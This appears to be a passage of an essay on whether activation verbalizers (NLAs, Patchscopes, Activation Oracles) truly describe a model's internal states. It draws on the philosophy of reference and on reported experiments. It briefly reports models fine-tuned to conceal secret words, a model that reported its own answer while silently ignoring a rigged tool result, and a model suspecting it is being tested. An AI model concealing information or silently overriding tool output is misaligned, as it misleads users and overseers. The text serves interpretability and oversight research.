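We could test this by adding the same vector to an activation from a different poem that was about to end in "rabbit". If that poem also ended in "mouse", the vector would be a direction that works across many states. If the vector worked only on the carrot couplet, that would suggest it depended on something more particular.

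The replacement on Haiku 3.5 is better evidence that words can capture a whole state, because the model still writes a suitable rhyme without the original vector. But any activation that leads to "mouse" would pass this test, so it shows at most that the text captured a class of states with the same effect on the output. A stricter test would reconstruct the activation from the unedited text. If this reconstruction left the model's probabilities almost unchanged, while reconstructions for neighbouring activations did not, that would be evidence that the text had captured what was distinctive about one state.

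Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' other experiment rules out a simpler explanation of the steering result. In the couplet, the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might just have made that word more likely. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its instructions showed a reward for even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in texts describing the activation at the end of the reward instruction. When they added the resulting vector at that point, the model gave odd numbers more often.

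The edit didn't change any number from even to odd, so the vector must have affected something earlier than the choice of number. It worked better than a random vector, and all the answers were still numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the text captures what the model believes about its situation. But the effect depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through the public version of the model.

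This experiment gives even less support to the claim that the text refers to one state. The researchers averaged the vectors from five texts, which tends to preserve what the texts share and cancel what differs between them. A general direction for "this is bad and not good" might have had the same effect. To test that, they could compare the averaged vector with one from an unrelated text in which "reward" also becomes "penalty", which would be a stricter control than a random vector.

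### Describing the difference between two activations

Dale and Reiter's procedure for choosing a description requires a contrast set, but a verbalizer normally receives only the target activation. One way to supply a contrast is to subtract another activation from the target and have the verbalizer describe the difference. *Verbalizing Activation Differences* tests this approach but does not connect it to theories of reference.

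The researchers began with word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They recorded an activation for each word, calculated king − man + woman, and gave the resulting vector to a verbalizer trained only on ordinary activations. They did this for 30,176 word combinations and generated four texts for each vector. When they took the activations at the words themselves, between 80% and 87% of the texts contained the expected word, depending on the model. The texts almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

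The verbalizer might have produced "queen" by describing "woman" and then moving to a related word. To test this, the researchers kept only cases in which the activation for the third word, such as "woman", never led to the expected answer on its own. In those cases, the combined vector still led to the expected answer in 77% to 82% of texts.

This result shows that the verbalizer responds systematically to directions. It also challenges the view that a fluent text must report on a real state. The model never computed king − man + woman in any run, so the vector is a value that never occurred as an activation. A reader who saw only the text could not know this. If reference depends on a link, the text can still be about the vector that the researcher inserted. But if the text refers to the occurrence it fits best, the best candidate may be an activation that the model computed while reading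 "queen".

In another experiment, the researchers used models that had been further trained to play a guessing game and conceal a secret word. Each of the four original models had twenty such versions, one for each word. The researchers gave an original model and its retrained version the same prompt, unrelated to the game, and subtracted one activation from the other at the same token. For most versions, the secret word appeared in the verbalizer's descriptions of these differences, usually at positions before the user's message, where the activations don't depend on what the user asks.

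In the earlier measurements, which used a different set of ordinary prompts, the retraining typically moved the activations by less than the error of an NLA with an FVE of 0.7. Subtraction helps because it removes most of what the two activations share, and scaling then enlarges the difference to full size. A feature that might get a few words or none in a description of the whole activation can dominate a description of the difference. In Dale and Reiter's terms, the contrast set has one member, and the text mostly describes what separates the target from it.

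Some of the successes were accidental. The verbalizer mentioned "book" for nearly every retrained model, and "song" quite often, so those mentions showed little about any particular model. It mentioned most other secret words more often for the model whose secret it was describing than for the other models.

The researchers then trained the verbalizer further, with a bonus for naming the right word. On seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B that it hadn't seen in training, the share of texts that named the secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of the wrong secrets mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

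Even a successful description of this kind doesn't single out one activation. The secret word comes from the retraining, so it is specific to one version of the model but can show up at many tokens and in many runs. We would learn more about a particular state by subtracting activations from neighbouring tokens in a single run, because most of the difference between them is local.

### Keeping the descriptions fixed and swapping the state

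A description that sounds specific to an activation might only be what one would expect from the prompt. To find out, we can keep the candidate descriptions fixed, change only the activation, and check whether the preferred description changes. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) reports such a test using Concept Lens, a method that matches activations with short phrases such as "black hole".

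Concept Lens first generates phrases from both the activation and the prompt. It then computes a vector for each phrase by running the model on the phrase followed by "The capital of France is Paris", taking the activations on that unrelated sentence, and subtracting their usual values. It ranks the phrases by how closely their vectors match the direction of the original activation.

The test prompts require the model to work out something the prompt doesn't name. In one, the model has to realise that an object with gravity strong enough to trap light is a black hole before it can answer "event horizon". Gong and colleagues chose the things and the facts, had the language model GPT-5.5 write the prompts, and filtered the results. This left 1,200 pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of fact about two different things. For the swap test, they kept only pairs for which the method had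 proposed the right phrase for both prompts. For each pair, they pooled the phrases proposed for the two prompts, at most fifty in all, and scored the same pool with each prompt's activation.

The table shows how often the right phrase for a prompt came in the top ten of its pool.

| Model | Pairs | With the prompt's own activation | With its partner's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 204 | 71.1% | 1.0% |
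| Gemma-3-12B | 131 | 88.2% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 124 | 65.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 98 | 73.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 204 | 61.0% | 4.2% |

A random order would put the right phrase in the top ten at least 20% of the time. Scores with the partner's activation are lower than that because it moves phrases that belong to the partner's prompt up the ranking. The phrases and their vectors stayed the same, so the change in ranking must come from the activation. When only the two right phrases were compared, each activation's own phrase ranked higher in 93% to 99% of cases.

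These figures come from favourable cases. Most of the 1,200 pairs didn't qualify, and for each model Gong and colleagues chose a layer where earlier checks had shown a clear signal.

More importantly for singular reference, separating two states is much easier than finding the best description of one. We can almost always use the scores to tell which of two states we have, but even with the right activation, the right phrase ranked first in its pool only 5% to 13% of the time. If we took the top phrase as the description of the state, we would usually have the wrong one.

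The method can also make fairly fine distinctions. Gong and colleagues tested 37 pairs of phrases that begin with the same token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee". For the two largest models, each activation favoured its own phrase in 26 and 25 of the pairs, so the activations contain information about more than the first token.

Gong and colleagues also used the vectors to change the models' answers. They removed the direction for one phrase from an activation and added the direction for its partner. The partner's answer then appeared among the model's ten most likely next tokens in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with 2% to 5% for random directions. The vectors came from activations on a sentence about Paris but changed answers about many other subjects, so this kind of control works through directions that very different states share.

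## Whether a description must be true to pick out its state

At a party, someone sees a man with a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The glass contains water. On Russell's analysis, the description fits nobody, unless another man is the only one in the room drinking a martini, in which case it fits him. But the question seems to be about the man with the glass, and a friend who knows him could answer it.

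Donnellan (1966) used this example in *Reference and Definite Descriptions* to argue that descriptions have two functions, only one of which requires the description to be true. If he was right, an NLA text could be wrong about an activation and still pick it out.

### What the speaker refers to and what the words refer to

*Donnellan* (Cohen, 2008) quotes Donnellan's definitions of two ways to use a description. Someone who uses a description *attributively* states something about whoever or whatever fits it. Someone who uses it *referentially* wants it to help the audience pick out a person or thing she already has in mind. The same description can be used either way. If the chairman of a teetotallers' society hears that a man is drinking a martini at the annual party and asks who the man drinking a martini is, he uses the description attributively, so he has asked about nobody if every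 glass contains water.

A speaker doesn't even have to believe the description. In another of Donnellan's examples, people who think the man on the throne is a usurper can still refer to him as "the king". Similarly, a researcher who checks an NLA text against the prompt and finds much of it false can keep using it as a label for the activation.

Kripke (1977) replied in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* that we can explain such examples without giving descriptions a second meaning. He distinguished the *speaker's referent*, roughly the thing the speaker wants to talk about and believes the words fit, from the *semantic referent*, the thing the words refer to under the rules of the language. This extends the distinction between what words mean and what someone means by them. The lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan* illustrate that distinction with a teacher who writes only that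 a student has excellent penmanship and always arrives on time in a letter of recommendation. The words are about handwriting and punctuality, but the teacher means that the student isn't much good.

At the party, then, the speaker refers to the man with the water, while her words refer to no one or to the real martini drinker. Kripke supported this with a thought experiment about a community whose language follows Russell's analysis by decree. Its members would still sometimes be wrong about what is in a glass, and they would still manage to ask about the right man. So the fact that English speakers manage it can't refute Russell's analysis of English. Kripke called his conclusions methodological and didn't claim to have proved Russell right. (Not everyone accepts the distinction. Bianchi (2019), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*, writes as a "non-believer".)

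These philosophers weren't writing about activations, but the distinction is useful for activations too. A researcher who repeats the NLA text's mistake about the carrot couplet by talking about "the activation just after the word 'rabbit'" still means the couplet's activation, although her words may fit an activation from another poem. It is less clear that the NLA text has a speaker's referent of its own, because the verbalizer would have to want to talk about something, so the intention may have to come from the researcher.

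At the party, the friend can see the man, and the word "martini" helps because he is holding the right kind of glass. But a reader of an NLA text can't look over the activations to find the one that nearly fits the description. We need experiments to find out whether a false text can lead a reader to the right activation.

### Two games for a speaker and a listener

Denamganaï approaches this through *referential games*, which researchers use to study how a shared language develops. These games go back to the philosopher David Lewis. A speaker sees a target and sends a message, a listener acts on the message, and both succeed if the action suits the target. The listener has to rebuild the target in a *generative* game, and choose it from several candidates in a *discriminative* game.

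NLA training is a generative game, since the reconstructor rebuilds one activation at a time and never has to distinguish it from another. Someone who uses an NLA to oversee a model is playing a discriminative game, since she has to choose between accounts of the activation. For example, she may want to know whether a user is asking about trademarks or copyright. The verbalizer has no information about which accounts she will compare, so its text will help her only if it happens to mention the detail on which they differ.

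Denamganaï gives every candidate account of an activation two attributes. *Provenance* is whether the account was produced to describe that activation or another one, and *truth* is whether it is true of that activation. An account of another activation can also be true of this one, for instance if it says only that the user writes in English. If someone edits a true account to make it false, it keeps its provenance. Provenance resembles what reference by link requires, and truth is part of what reference by fit requires, though Denamganaï doesn't make this comparison.

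### False texts that find their activation

Nothing in an NLA chooses between accounts, so Denamganaï built a listener from the reconstructor. It turns each account c into a vector and compares that vector with the real activation h:

score(c) = cos(AR(c), h).

The account with the higher score counts as the listener's choice. The study is a single-author draft from October 2026 and covers one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. It uses one activation from each of forty real conversations and treats the verbalizer's own text as the true account.

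The easy version compared each true account with eight accounts of activations from other conversations. The true accounts won all 320 comparisons. In a related test, the listener received one account and had to find the matching activation among all forty. It succeeded 95.0% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

For the hard version, Denamganaï had another language model rewrite each account to make one claim false and change little else. These one-claim rivals kept 96% to 98% of the original tokens. He counted a new claim as false if its content didn't occur in the conversation, and used only rivals whose meaning a language model judged to have changed. Only 48% passed, which left 35 conversations.

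The true account beat these rivals in only 60.2% of comparisons (standard error 6.7 percentage points). The 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is compatible with guessing. Asking for two or four false claims made little difference, perhaps because the rewriting model still changed only one or two words.

Given the falsified descriptions, the listener picked the right activation out of the forty 94.9% of the time, almost as often as with the originals. For this listener and this contrast set, a description containing a false claim can still pick out the right state.

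One result weakly suggests that truth matters. Denamganaï also swapped single words mechanically, without trying to make any particular claim false. He had predicted that the listener would reject these swaps more easily than fluent falsehoods, but the opposite happened. The original description won 60.2% of comparisons against false claims, but between 48.0% and 50.9% against six kinds of mechanical swap, which is no better than chance. This difference is only suggestive, because paired comparisons gave p-values of 0.048, 0.096 and 0.075.

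### Trademark and copyright

Denamganaï gives an example description with nine claims, one of them about trademark compliance. Its rival changes only the word "trademark" to "copyright". If all nine original claims are true, the rival has eight true claims and one false one.

Angles show why the listener barely reacts. Its reconstruction from an original text is typically 22° away from the real activation. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by about 1.6°, and the movement is almost at right angles to the existing error. If it were exactly at right angles, the new error θ would satisfy

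cos θ = cos 22° × cos 1.6°,

which gives θ ≈ 22.06°. In the same way, someone who stands 22 metres from a tree and steps 1.6 metres sideways ends up only about six centimetres farther from it.

Denamganaï's measurements, which are averages over conversations, agree with this calculation.

| Change to the text | Increase in the reconstruction's error |
|---|---|
| one mechanical word swap | 0.05° |
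| one false claim | 0.06° |
| other words that the verbalizer ranked highly | 0.24° |
| a light paraphrase that keeps every claim | 1.78° |
| the text for a different activation | 23.86° |

In the trademark example, the light paraphrase changes four words and keeps all nine claims. On average, a light paraphrase increases the reconstructor's error about thirty times as much as a false claim does, even though the paraphrase stays true and the false claim barely changes the wording. Denamganaï conjectures, but hasn't proved, that this happens because small changes in wording lead to small changes in the reconstructed vector, whether or not they make the text false.

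Unfamiliar wording can't explain most of the listener's failures, since the rivals consist almost entirely of the verbalizer's own words. An outside model wrote the false claims, though, and its style might have been unfamiliar to the reconstructor. Denamganaï tested this by having the same model reword sixty texts without changing their claims. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction 2.1% as far as the text for another activation would, while shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. About one rewrite in twenty moved it more than 25% as far, and a few cases like these may account for much of the 1.78° average.

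### Whether the original texts were true

The experiment depends on the verbalizer's text being true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They had a language model split NLA texts into separate claims and check each one against the source text. For the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, the source contradicted or failed to support 92.6% of the claims. Some of these may still be correct, since a good guess about how a text will continue would also count as unsupported.

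If the original claim was already false, replacing it with another falsehood gives the listener nothing true to choose. Suppose that a share p of the altered claims were true to begin with, and that a perfect listener always recognises these and guesses in the remaining cases. It would win

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

of its comparisons. With p at 20%, that is 60%, which is almost exactly Denamganaï's result. With p at 7.4%, the share of claims that Lek and colleagues found supported, even a perfect listener would win only about 54%.

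The 60.2% could mean that the reconstructor is bad at detecting truth, or that the verbalizer's texts contained little truth to detect. The angles are better evidence that the reconstructor is bad at detecting truth, because a false claim moved the reconstruction so little.

The choice of listener also matters. Denamganaï regards the reconstructor as a generous stand-in for a human reader, because it trained with the verbalizer and its score uses the real activation, which no human reader sees. But comparing angles may miss information in the reconstructor's output. A small additional model given this output scored 0.903 at telling original texts from reworded ones, compared with 0.533 for the angle alone. However, rewording a text doesn't make it false, and Denamganaï hasn't tested the additional model on the false rivals.

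All the false claims in the experiment were about the conversation, so anyone with the transcript could check them. The results don't show how well an NLA describes what a model plans or intends.

The contrast set was also easy. The forty conversations were unrelated and differed in topic, language and tone, so a description could be wrong about several things and still be closest to its own activation. An activation from one token earlier in the same conversation would be much harder to distinguish, but the experiment didn't include any of these.

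Lek and colleagues tested closer alternatives by pairing similar source texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They gave a separate language model only an NLA text and asked it a question whose answer differs between the two source texts. They then divided the probability the model gave to the correct answer after reading the right NLA text by the probability it gave to that answer after reading the partner's NLA text. During the training of three open-model NLAs, the typical ratio rose from about two or three to between three and eleven.

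An outside reader can use even texts with many unsupported claims to help tell two similar sources apart. But these pairs differ in a fact that someone chose in advance, and neighbouring activations may differ in ways that are harder to ask about.

### Which claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the false claims in texts from their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. They ran the NLA on ordinary passages and used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to extract the claims its texts made about each passage and judge whether they were true. The judge was mostly reliable but made some mistakes.

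Themes and recurring claims held up best, so the researchers advise readers to rely on them. Some specific details, including alleged quotations, held up less well.

Most false claims were still related to the passage. For example, one description mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real set of Korean annals, when the passage was about Korean historical records but didn't name that source. As in the martini case, where the man isn't drinking a martini but is holding a martini glass, a false claim can help a listener because it suggests something true.

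In an example from Lek and colleagues, the source says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA text calls him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell in one sentence. All three names are wrong, but a reader could probably still match the text to its source, because it describes someone giving a person's real name and two of the invented surnames end like Grizzell.

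To find out how much the reconstructor relies on true claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the passage worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both patterns were noisy, so the reconstructor isn't a dependable way to check a particular claim.

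Even if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, neither of two studies found that better reconstruction leads to fewer false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose as reconstruction improved. The studies used different models and judges, so their results may not conflict.

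Lek and colleagues also show that true information can fail to increase the usual reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a text says truthfully that it points east or west. This rules out half the possibilities, but the reconstructor has to give one direction, and the text doesn't lower the average error of any direction. If the reconstructor guesses east, it is exactly right half the time and as wrong as possible the other half, for an average squared error of 2. The average is also 2 without the text, so the text adds nothing to the reward.

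Lek and colleagues therefore changed the task so that the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and tries to remove the noise. "East or west" is now useful, because it excludes directions that the noisy copy alone leaves open. The resulting texts had fewer unsupported or contradicted claims than those from standard training: 71.9% instead of 83.7% for Qwen, 60.8% instead of 77.8% for Gemma, and 72.8% instead of 81.3% for a third model, Apertus. A reader who saw only the text could still choose the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 95% of the time. So at least some of the false claims in standard NLA texts aren't needed to identify the source, although Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the training runs may have contributed.

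### Enough information without a true account

Šekrst and Geld argue that good reconstruction shows that a text is *sufficient* (it contains enough information to rebuild the activation) but not that it is *faithful* (the activation plays the role the text describes).

In the example about softening bad news, suppose we replace the clause about the state's role with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score changes only if the new words change how close the reconstructed vector is to the activation. If it stays equally close, the false explanation scores as well as the true one. We could tell them apart by intervening on the state, because the two explanations predict different behaviour when it changes.

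Šekrst and Geld compare an NLA text to a witness's description of a suspect, which may be good enough for the police to find him even if the witness is wrong about what he did that night.

They interpret the deletion test in the same way. If the reconstructor responded to truth, they argue, it shouldn't matter whether a false claim was related to the passage. It does matter, as we would expect if the reconstructor responded to how close the words bring its output to the activation. On this interpretation, true claims help more only because they tend to bring the output closer.

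This seems right about what the score measures, but it overstates the contrast with truth. The claim about the Joseon annals is false, but it implies that the passage has to do with Korean history, which is true. A listener that used only a claim's true implications would also benefit more from related falsehoods than from unrelated ones. The deletion test can't distinguish these two explanations. The trademark experiment is better evidence for Šekrst and Geld, because it makes a specific claim false while barely changing the wording.

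When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", the model's rhyme changed too, which could be taken to show that the descriptive words matter. Šekrst and Geld accept that they do. In their view, the new word directs the reconstructor to a different region of activation space. The experiment on the model's output answered the separate question of whether the state there does what the word suggests.

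Their use of "refer" is less clear. They hold that a report can serve as evidence about a state only if the state caused the report and the report is about the state. They say that an NLA meets the first condition but doesn't settle whether the second is met, yet they also say that reconstruction determines which state a sentence refers to. They partly resolve this by applying the two conditions to different parts of a text. On their account, causation is enough for the part that identifies the state, but the part about the state's role needs an independent check. A defender of reference by link would say instead that both parts are about the same activation, and that the check shows whether the second part is true of it.

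### Checks that don't use the reconstruction score

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer evidence beyond reconstruction. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The NLA texts suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language well before it started writing in it. In five transcripts with five different languages, the texts repeatedly mentioned the right language and rarely mentioned other foreign ones. The researchers later found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. These examples fit what the NLA texts suggested, and nothing in the NLA's training could have produced the match.

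Another case comes closer to directly testing what a state does. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the experimenters had rigged the tool to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and was relying on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool ran, and its estimated contribution was larger than that of the feature for the tool's result.

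Šekrst and Geld acknowledge these checks and point out that each uses a method other than reconstruction. This supports their argument about the score, but the checks also show that an NLA text can be right about a state's role. The checks cover a few chosen cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often such claims are right.

Some of the checks also establish less than the texts state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLA texts to detect whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They sampled fifty tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the fifty texts indicated suspicion. The share of transcripts counted was above 5% on ten of sixteen evaluations, compared with 4% for real coding work. On seven of those ten evaluations, the model never voiced suspicion. The rate rose or fell as expected when the researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal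 representation of being tested, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

This is good evidence that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that it doesn't show that the state is a *belief* about being tested. A state that represented artificial wording or the usual format of a benchmark would probably respond to the same changes. They make a similar point about the experiment that changed "reward" to "penalty". The added vector may have worked much like a new line in the prompt. If so, the original state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

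As in the martini case, the researchers may have picked out the right state and still be describing it wrongly. Šekrst and Geld add that the independent check is often missing where people most want to use NLAs, such as finding out whether a model has a hidden goal. They suggest editing the clause about a state's role and running the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score is no evidence for the clause. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behavior matches the clause.

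### What each view makes of the copyright text

The falsified text about copyright is a good test for the three views of reference, because it usually finds its activation despite being wrong about it. (None of the NLA studies discusses the views in these terms.)

On a strict view of reference by fit, the text doesn't refer to the activation, because the activation doesn't satisfy everything in it. The listener still identifies the activation, but does so from a partly false description. On the cluster version of the view, a text can refer despite one false claim in nine if the other eight are specific enough, but not if most of its claims are false. If the figures from Lek and colleagues are even roughly right, most of the claims in many NLA texts are false.

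A defender could say instead that a text refers to whichever activation its reconstruction is closest to. In a pool of forty, this rule picks the right activation for about 95% of the falsified texts. But the paraphrase results show that a reconstruction can become less close even when the text's claims stay the same. The rule lets false texts refer, but it abandons the idea that a text refers to what it is true of.

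The sceptic's simpler explanation is that both versions of the text describe roughly the same kind of state, a state from a conversation about legal compliance, and the pool contains only one of that kind. We could test this by adding an activation from a conversation identical to the trademark one except that it concerns copyright. If the texts refer by fit, the original should match the trademark activation and the falsified version should match the copyright one. If the sceptic is right, it should be hard to tell the two activations apart from either text. Denamganaï didn't run this test. The results with pairs of similar sources suggest that NLA texts would do better than chance, so the sceptic may be right about some details and wrong about others.

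If a description refers by its link to a source, the falsified text can still refer to the trademark activation, because the outside model produced it by editing text that came from that activation. Similarly, someone who passes on a story about a real person and gets a detail wrong is still talking about that person. Denamganaï also counts the edited text as an account of the same activation. A researcher who uses the text to describe that activation says something partly false about it. If she used the same words to describe an imaginary conversation about copyright, the link would no longer determine what she meant.

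The link would hold even if every claim were false and no reader could identify the activation from the text. This view is therefore the best account of how an inaccurate NLA text can still be about its state, but it means that knowing which state a text is about gives us no reason to believe its claims.

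## Whether the words describe the activation or the text that produced it

The NLA text for the carrot couplet mentions nonsense verse, a character who steals carrots and a newline. Anyone who had read the couplet's first line could have written that without access to an activation, and "rabbit" is a fairly obvious guess for a rhyme with "grab it". The text could therefore be true but describe only the couplet, in which case the activation did little more than carry the couplet to the verbalizer.

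Most of the evidence on this comes from other methods for putting activations into words, some of them older than NLAs.

### Putting questions to an activation

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, move an activation from one prompt into another that asks about it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the source prompt, such as a sentence about France, and copy one activation h.
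2. If necessary, convert h with a function f, for instance because a different model will read it.
3. Run a second prompt, such as "The capital of X is", up to a chosen layer.
4. Replace the vector at X with f(h) and let the model continue.

If the model continues with "Paris", h helped produce that answer, because nothing else from the source prompt reaches the second prompt. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the computation after step 4 can add information. The vector might carry only "France", and the model could supply "Paris" from what it learned in training.

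*SelfIE* (2024) also uses a model's own ability to produce text to explain its internal vectors. Neither method trains the model for this task, but LatentQA, by Alexander Pan and colleagues, does. As Barez and colleagues explain, another language model writes a question and answer about some attribute, such as a persona, and a "control prompt" that gives the target model that attribute. The verbalizer then learns to answer the question from the target's activations. This training, called latent interpretation tuning (LIT), gives the verbalizer the activations for every token at one layer, so its answers aren't about a single activation.

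Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a wider mixture of about a million examples. Their oracles answer questions about a model's instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether its sentiment is positive), and predict up to twenty tokens before or after the ones whose activations they receive. The program adds each activation v to the vector h that the oracle has at a placeholder:

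h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.

As with an NLA, the activation's length drops out and only its direction remains.

Nearly all the right answers in this training are facts about text. An oracle would therefore do well by recovering the words from the activations and answering from those words, and the training does little to reward any other method.

### A control that sees only the prompt

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether earlier evaluations could detect this. They call information *privileged* if we can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by using the model from outside, for example by prompting it.

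Their first test used six fact-retrieval tasks from earlier work on verbalizers. In one, the prompt mentions a country and the question is what currency that country uses. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first twenty tokens. The target and the verbalizer started as copies of the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. LIT received the activations for the whole prompt. Patchscopes received one activation, which the researchers inserted at each layer in turn, and they counted the answer as correct if any attempt succeeded. The control was the ordinary model, which received the prompt and the question as text and no activations.

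In a second test, Li and colleagues examined whether a verbalizer could succeed by recovering the prompt first. They trained a separate model, the inverter, on 8.8 million passages to turn activations back into text. They then gave the recovered prompt, which might contain errors, to an ordinary copy of Llama and asked it the same questions. The last column of the table shows the results when the inverter had the activations for every token.

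| Task | LIT | Patchscopes | Prompt only | Recovered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| a food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| an athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| an athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| a product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| a star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

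LIT did significantly better than the control on the two questions about athletes and significantly worse on foods, but their averages were equal. With another model, Ministral 8B, the control did best, averaging 0.68 against 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes. The scoring may also have favoured LIT, because LIT learned to give short answers and an ordinary model may not reach its answer within twenty tokens.

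Recovering a prompt from one activation is harder. The better of two inverters led to an average of about 0.3, somewhat below Patchscopes. When Li and colleagues limited Patchscopes to one layer and one attempt, a fairer comparison, its average fell to about 0.1.

So a verbalizer could have got these scores by inferring the prompt and answering from general knowledge. The tie between LIT and the control is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the control also had access to the target's states within its own computation. When Llama processes a prompt, it computes the same activations that the researchers would have extracted, since later text doesn't affect them. To tell whether an answer draws on the target's knowledge or the verbalizer's, we need a target and a verbalizer whose knowledge differs.

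### When the target and the verbalizer know different things

Li and colleagues arranged this with invented people. They retrained the target on biographies and interviews that gave each person a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. The prompts left these facts out, and the verbalizer hadn't learned them, so it could only guess them or get them from the target's activations.

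In the first version of the data, the facts matched stereotypes about the people's names. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for a model given only the prompt. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and LIT's score for countries fell to 3%. When they gave the verbalizer activations from the target trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotyped facts more closely than the facts the target had learned. In the third version, the researchers made up both the names and the facts, and every method scored zero on all six questions.

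(Patchscopes still scored 24% on sports and 27% on board games after the shuffle. Li and colleagues attribute this to its many attempts and the small number of plausible answers.)

They then used a larger set of made-up people, with at most ten possible answers to each question, and taught the verbalizer the facts about these people too. It now answered some questions correctly, but it did about as well when the target had never learned the facts. The table gives the average over the six questions.

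| Who knows the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| target only (earlier data) | 0 | 0 |
| target and verbalizer | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| verbalizer only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

In the last row, a verbalizer that faithfully reported the target's knowledge would have scored zero. These verbalizers apparently inferred the person's name from the activations and then answered from their own stored knowledge. Similarly, an interpreter who knows Alice could answer from their own knowledge when asked what a witness knows about her.

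A simple classifier trained directly on the activations also averaged about 0.25, so the activations did contain some of the missing information. The verbalizers may therefore have used the target's knowledge in the second row, but their scores are not evidence that they did.

A verbalizer's words can therefore come from the target's state, the prompt or the verbalizer's own knowledge. Even when the activation caused the words, their content may have come from the prompt or the verbalizer's knowledge. In the last row, the activation caused the answer by supplying the name, but the answer's content came from elsewhere.

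Li and colleagues worked with models of about 8 billion parameters and mostly with questions and answers, and they didn't test NLAs.

### Why NLAs face the same problem

The prompt is very useful for rebuilding an activation, because an NLA's reconstructor is a copy of the target model and would do much the same computation if given a text that repeated the prompt word for word. Guessing the prompt might therefore be the best way to get a high score.

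Chalnev's system, which resembles an NLA, seems to do roughly this. Chalnev considers its texts mostly guesses about the surrounding context. For a story in which Alice gives away apples, the system's decoder (the verbalizer) produced text about Sarah giving away marbles. Denamganaï reports that Chalnev took the system's success at retrieving activations as a sign that the translation into text and back works, not that the descriptions are good.

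Chalnev also noticed that a decoder can add its own inferences. If an activation shows that the model is partway through a sum, the decoder might solve the sum and report the answer, even if the activation didn't contain it. In his arithmetic test, the decoder instead left out information that the activation did contain. On problems with two-digit answers, a simple classifier could always read the first digit from the activation, but the decoder's text included that digit only 52% of the time.

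Denamganaï also describes a study by Audrey Anurin, who concluded that the released open-weight NLAs largely summarise their input. A reconstructor trained for one model could use texts written by another model's verbalizer, though its performance fell by roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Such texts probably contain more about the prompt than about how a particular model processed it.

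### Information that the prompt doesn't contain

Karvonen and colleagues offer the best reply to Li and colleagues. They trained their oracles only on activations from an original model, then applied them to retrained versions containing new information that the oracles had never learned.

One test used twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B, each retrained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word wasn't in the prompt, and the oracle wasn't told which word each version was hiding. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

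They also rebuilt the test with invented people, using facts that didn't match the names. Across three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training. For Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. These scores are low, but the target model's knowledge was fragile. It answered open questions correctly more than 80% of the time but was close to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

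Verbalizers can sometimes report what a model has learned, but this information may not be privileged. Researchers also recovered some of the secrets by having the model continue a text that began "The secret is...". Li and colleagues don't count information as privileged if prompting the model can reveal it, even if the original prompt didn't contain it.

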